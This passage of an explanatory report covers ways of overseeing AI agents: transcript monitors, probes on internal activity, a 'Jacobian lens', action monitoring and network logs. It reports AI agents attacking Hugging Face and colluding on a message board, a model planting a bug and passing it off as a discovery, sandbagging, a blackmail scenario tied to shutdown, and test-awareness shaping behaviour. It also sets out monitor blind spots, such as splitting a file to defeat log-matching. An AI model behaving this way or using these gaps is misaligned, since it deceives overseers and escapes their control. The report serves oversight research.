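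Companies can also focus monitoring on the riskiest work. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this because an agent that summarizes meetings needs less scrutiny than one that runs compliance checks on loans. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 transcripts come from risky work and contain 9 of the 10 bad ones. If the company monitors only those 10,000, it catches about 8 bad transcripts and gets 100 false alerts, and reviewing all the alerts takes nine hours. Nobody would monitor the other 90,000, though, so the plan depends on knowing in advance which work is likely to produce bad transcripts.

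Few people can stay alert through hundreds of false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of security operations center workers report burnout. In the example, more than 99 of every 100 alerts are false, so a reviewer is in much the same position as a Claude Code user who approves 97 percent of requests. The work can also require expertise. A reviewer may have to decide whether a bank's agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against a customer.

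Companies may respond to overload by weakening the monitor. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that developers tend to remove rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule against something that happens once in five years will look useless for most of that time, so removing it seems sensible even if the rule is needed.

### What the developers' own monitoring covers

A company may monitor nearly all of one kind of work while its worst incident happens in another kind that it doesn't monitor. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses one of its strongest reasoning models to monitor around 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. That traffic didn't include the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its incident report that it had concentrated on internal coding and paid less attention to research work.

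OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. By August 2026, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After concluding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever that model used tools.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of when the monitor detects a problem, but the detection may come well after the agent acted. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond, which would help when they are asleep.

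Anthropic has people read much less. Help Net Security describes a layered system in which people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Mint's September figure was about 50 urgent cases a week out of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts. The two reports may describe different dates or different systems. If Mint's figures are right, software dismisses more than 99.9 percent of the transcripts it flags before a person sees them, so the review depends almost entirely on how good that software is.

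Google DeepMind published a plan in June for monitoring its agents. Srikumar and Nguyen quote the company's warning that developers will need "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee" agents. In March, one of Meta's internal agents exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

All these systems need maintenance. When a developer switches its staff to a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. The rules are therefore out of date when people know least about the model.

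### How AI read the Hugging Face records

Investigators use many of the same techniques as monitors, but they can look for something specific. The simplest technique is a text search. To find the agents that had used the main message board, OpenAI searched its transcripts for the name of the folder where they had posted, together with the two letters they put at the start of each message. The search found 1,196 transcripts.

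An earlier set of about 285 came from a search for signs of the break-in. It is useful for reconstructing the attack but misleading about how many agents took part, because agents that read the board and did nothing are less likely to appear in it. METR asked how OpenAI had assembled the earlier set, and OpenAI later provided the larger one.

A search finds only what someone thought to look for. Other tools have a model read, label and summarize each transcript, so an investigator can count the labels or read the few passages that matter. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study posted on the forum LessWrong, urges people who run safety tests to also look for faults in the test, such as a broken tool or an agent that refused to take part, because these could make an agent look less capable than it is.

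Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often with each agent directing many others. The agents sorted 1.2 million message board entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, traced messages to the agents that had written them, and picked out passages for the investigators to read.

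The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Paying people $30 an hour to read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would have cost about $2 million. METR believes that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time.

The team could check some of the results directly. It drew 100 messages at random, tried to find the action that had posted each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. It also reconstructed when each action had happened and checked its method's results against 20 exact times from OpenAI's records.

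Other results were much harder to check. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often difficult to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

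The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen access to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

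This kind of error is worrying in a monitor. Both analysis agents found the right passage and identified what had happened, but they accepted the misbehaving model's reasons for it. A person who read only their summaries would also have thought those reasons were sound.

### Weaker monitors and shared blind spots

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR says it noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis but can't rule it out. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post about the investigation, said using Sol might be fine for now but called the method "laughably unacceptable" if models really do scheme together.

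The commenter is right in principle that anything that leads one copy of a model to misbehave could lead another copy, assigned to investigate it, to cover for it. But the investigation produced a damning account of what the agents had done, including those that ran on Sol, so Sol evidently didn't hide everything.

The physics experiment offers a little evidence on whether models are more lenient when checking work from their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro read some of its own solutions, and Fable 5 read some by Claude Opus 4.7. Neither caught significantly fewer errors in its own family's work than in other models'. But the samples were small, and a model that catches its own family's physics mistakes might still deliberately conceal that family's misconduct.

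Using a monitor from another developer would reduce the risk but not remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The company being monitored would also have to let a competitor's model read its own model's raw reasoning. OpenAI was reluctant to allow this, and temporarily had the UK AI Security Institute process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

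Developers also have no stronger model to monitor their most capable one. In the physics experiment, the three weakest monitors barely did better than chance. Good evidence can partly make up for a monitor's weakness. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the small model Qwen3 32B caught 96.2 percent of the errors behind wrong answers, compared with 98.8 percent for Fable 5. A weak monitor that can check whether a second copy of a folder exists may be more useful than a stronger one that has to guess. This doesn't help where nobody has such evidence, as with the right answers that rested on bad arguments.

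### Who checks the monitor

The most direct way to test a monitor is to add transcripts with known misconduct to the ones it reads and count how many it catches. If it catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for cases like those is probably between 83 and 94 percent. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this general kind, which regularly check whether its security controls still work. Realistic test cases are hard to make. Yeadon and colleagues used natural errors because a flaw that someone inserts may not resemble the ones models produce.

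People can find common problems by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed, but they will probably miss rare ones. In the earlier example, the monitor misses one bad transcript a week among about 99,000 that it passes. Someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

People who can judge the monitor's decisions also help, but even experts disagree with each other. When six annotators in the physics study's pilot checked the same solutions, any two agreed about 86 percent of the time on whether there was an error and only 43 percent of the time on which step it was in. A monitor that disagrees with one expert may therefore be right.

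METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an outside study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and of how the companies monitor them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. An outsider testing whether a monitor would catch this has to check which runs reach the monitor, since it can't flag a transcript it never receives.

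## Tools that watch internal activity and actions

A monitor that receives every transcript still has access only to what the model wrote. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who also studies the inner workings of language models, thinks it is a mistake to depend on that text. He argued this after a workshop on monitoring chains of thought in July 2026.

### The case against depending on the text

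Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks. Potts considers its value for oversight a lucky side effect, and he expects performance to take priority if the two conflict. Some people at the workshop wanted to protect oversight by getting models to write out all their computation. Some even favored banning recurrent designs, which let a model reason at length without writing.

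Potts objects that no text could record all of a model's reasoning. A model does a lot of computation while processing the question, before it writes anything, and does more to produce each later token. If the model arrives at something objectionable before it starts to write, the evidence is in its internal states, so he would focus on tools that read those states.

Others at the workshop worried less, because current models are bad at deceiving people through their reasoning. Potts was surprised to hear this from people who expect AI to improve quickly. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra showed far more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, which supports his point.

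He still thinks the text is of some use. Before OpenAI had released any reasoning from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, he bet that it contained a detailed record of what they did, and METR's investigation largely confirmed this. He also admits that his conclusion is convenient for someone in his field, and he isn't confident that existing tools are good enough.

Nobody can read a model's internal activity directly. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token in each layer as 10,000 numbers. That makes a million unlabeled numbers per token, or 27 billion for a 27,000-token task.

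### How a probe works

A probe reduces these numbers to a single score. To build one that detects requests for help with a cyberattack, a developer goes through these steps:

1. Collect example texts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Have the model read them, and save the numbers it computes for every token at one layer, usually near the middle.
3. Fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones.
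4. Try the weights on other labeled texts and choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.
5. Score new text as the model processes it, and flag anything above the threshold.

The simplest version, a linear probe, uses this formula:

token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

probe score = average of the token scores + b

The x's are the d numbers the model computed for a token, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a fitted constant. For example, if a token had only three numbers, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and b equal to 0, its score would be 1.8.

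This adds almost no delay because the model has to compute the x's anyway. With 10,000 numbers per token, the probe needs 10,000 extra multiplications, while a model with 100 billion parameters already does roughly 100 billion. The probe can also keep a running total, which lets it update the score with every token without reprocessing earlier text.

### Probes for Google's Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested whether probes could recognize cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a hard test because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The table compares a linear probe, the improved probe that the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the requests as text:

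| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed after a model disguised them as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose ten consecutive suspicious tokens score 6 each and all others score −1. In a 50-token prompt the average is 0.4, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. The selected probe instead averages over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 6 in both cases.

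Keeping the highest result can also cause false alarms, because harmless text has more chances to score high in a long prompt. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

In the paper's full results, the selected probe performs slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a caption says the new probes perform better than language models. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The team also let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Chance doesn't explain the saving, but it may explain the lower error, because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

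Someone worried about rare disasters would judge the probes more harshly than the weighted error suggests, because that measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A probe can score 2.64 percent and still miss 42 percent of the disguised attacks. Google has put probes based on this work into its Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

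They also tested only what users send to the model, not its own reasoning or actions, or whether a probe could stop a response partway through. Probes have been less consistent at detecting a model's own misconduct. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes the institute's attempts to detect sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The first results were very positive, but probes did worse in later rounds.

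A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. A probe for an applicant's postcode would react to every application the bank's model reads, because every form includes a postcode. To learn whether the postcode decided the case, the bank would still have to change it and run the model again.

### Turning internal activity into words

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose beforehand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a tool that doesn't require this choice, called the Jacobian lens. It takes a model's activity at one layer and lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

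To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity at that layer would change the activity at the top of the network, for the same token and for later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts. The average is a table of numbers, J, which they apply to new activity h as follows:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning top-layer activity into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many texts filters out how the model uses a concept in any one text, leaving its general readiness to put the concept into words.

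For a single word, the lens works as a probe whose weights come from the model's own structure instead of labeled examples. Watching for 20 words therefore takes about as much computation as running 20 probes.

The words can reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so it was using that pattern to get the answer.

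In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent.

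So the model's good behavior depended partly on suspecting a test, although it still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons. Someone reading the original reasoning could have seen that it suspected a test, but not what it would have done otherwise.

### What the words leave out

The lens produces a list of words with no grammar. If it showed "copy", "missing" and "delete" for the agent with the full disk, the words could come from reasoning that the copy may be missing or from a check that found nothing missing. The lens also works poorly for ideas that have no single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists.

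In another case, a user showed Claude Opus 4.6 a function that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. The lens showed the words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". An AI investigator asked to work out whether the model knew what it was doing called this evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

The same investigator scored 10 out of 10 on this case with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes internal activity in sentences, compared with 4.5 with the lens. The comparison was biased toward the autoencoder because the researchers had used its output to establish the correct answers. Such tools also cost more to run, and their descriptions sometimes include things that have no basis in the activity.

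The more serious gap is that the lens misses much of what a model does. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing text is so well practiced that it bypasses these patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced form of misbehavior might do the same.

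That would be a problem for the bank, because a bias against one postcode may be so automatic that neither the lens nor the written reasoning shows it.

### Watching only what the agent does

An action-only monitor sees an agent's commands, their results and the messages it sends, but none of its reasoning. An agent has to act to damage anything outside itself, so this monitor has something to examine even when the agent writes no reasoning. Taylor and colleagues describe action-only monitoring as a minimum level of oversight that isn't sufficient on its own. It works best when the harmful act is obviously incriminating.

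The experts interviewed disagreed about how much added safeguards could help. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists some, such as blocking or undoing a suspicious step, or having the model produce another one. If such safeguards are enough, a developer needs less proof that the model itself is trustworthy.

*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* examined thousands of runs, many with more than 100 actions. Outside monitors were good at catching misbehavior that looked suspicious, but worse when the agent hid it among normal operations. Training agents to report themselves gave more consistent results. That approach depends on agents still reporting themselves in real use, and the institute's experts disagreed about whether this kind of training carries over.

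### Network and access logs

Fixed rules that use ordinary computer records can stop some acts without any AI. A network log records which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. An access log records which account opened a file or used a key, and whether the system allowed it. Rules can use the same information to refuse a connection to an unknown address, reject a withdrawn key or cut off a download that exceeds a limit. These checks take a fraction of a second, and a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't affect them.

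A rule of this kind could have saved the folder on the full disk. The storage system would check its list of backups and refuse to delete any folder without a second copy. This would work without anyone reading the agent's reasoning, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents, which leave extensive logs, but is neither practical nor socially acceptable for human staff.

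Rules do less well when every step is allowed. Here is an invented log from a company with two agents:

| Time | Log entry | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:02 | Agent A reads the customer table | It is preparing a sales report |
| 09:10 | Agent A saves a 60-megabyte compressed file in a shared folder | It is storing data for the report |
| 11:40 | Agent B copies a 60-megabyte file to the software store | It is publishing an update |
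| 11:52 | The software store sends 60 megabytes to an outside address | It is sending the update to a partner |

Each entry is routine, but together they may show customer data leaving the company. A program could link them by file size, but a nightly backup also reads, compresses and sends data, so it would set off the same alarm. An agent could also prevent the sizes from matching by splitting the file in six. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this as a general problem for oversight because warning signs can be spread across the parts of a system or emerge only when someone combines them.

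Where the log is kept also matters. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, so a log covering only the test machines' connections would presumably have shown nothing but permitted contact.

### How these tools compare with reading the text

| What people watch | Time needed to react | Main blind spot | Use in 2026 | What a person can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | Seconds for a program, often much longer for a person | Whatever the model leaves out | Widespread, but less reliable for some newer models | The model's own sentences |
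| Probes | Almost none | Anything they weren't built to detect | Some commercial products | A score without a reason |
| Words from internal activity | Very little, for a few chosen words | Practiced habits and complex ideas | Research and audits | A list of words that is hard to confirm |
| Actions | Seconds for a program | Harm that resembles routine work | Widespread | Commands and their results |
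| Network and access logs | A fraction of a second with fixed rules | Permitted steps that add up to harm | Standard in computing | Times, addresses and files |

The fastest tools give a person the least information. If a probe gives an agent's next command a score of 0.93, a reviewer can't tell whether a real danger or an unusual file name caused it. It makes sense to use the score to pause the agent and show the reviewer the command and the reasoning before it. With the fake bug, the lens gave its warning before the model had written anything incriminating, but perhaps only a few words earlier, which is enough time for a program to act but not for a person.

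In their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues judged that methods for reading internal activity are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes were starting to enter commercial use, while more advanced methods remained experimental. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether training by reward changes how models represent concepts, because such changes could make it harder to build tools that read those representations. Probes generally need refitting for each new model, whereas a text monitor can often read a new model's reasoning without changes.

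People who develop these tools mostly accept that judgment. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens takes little enough compute to flag transcripts for review at scale, but they decline to claim that watching it would be enough. *Rogue AI Agents and the Call for White-Box Monitoring*, a LessWrong post, calls text and actions great signals and argues only that high-stakes decisions may need more. Potts wants much more investment because he expects the text to get worse. That is compatible with the institute's view of the current tools.

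Combining tools helps most if they fail for different reasons. The institute therefore recommends that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops reacting, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to represent the misbehavior differently, and the developer can no longer use the probe to tell which.

Few people outside the developers can use tools that read a model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to this activity because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A firm that uses agents but lacks this access can still record every command, connection and file access on its own machines, and block those it has prohibited in advance.
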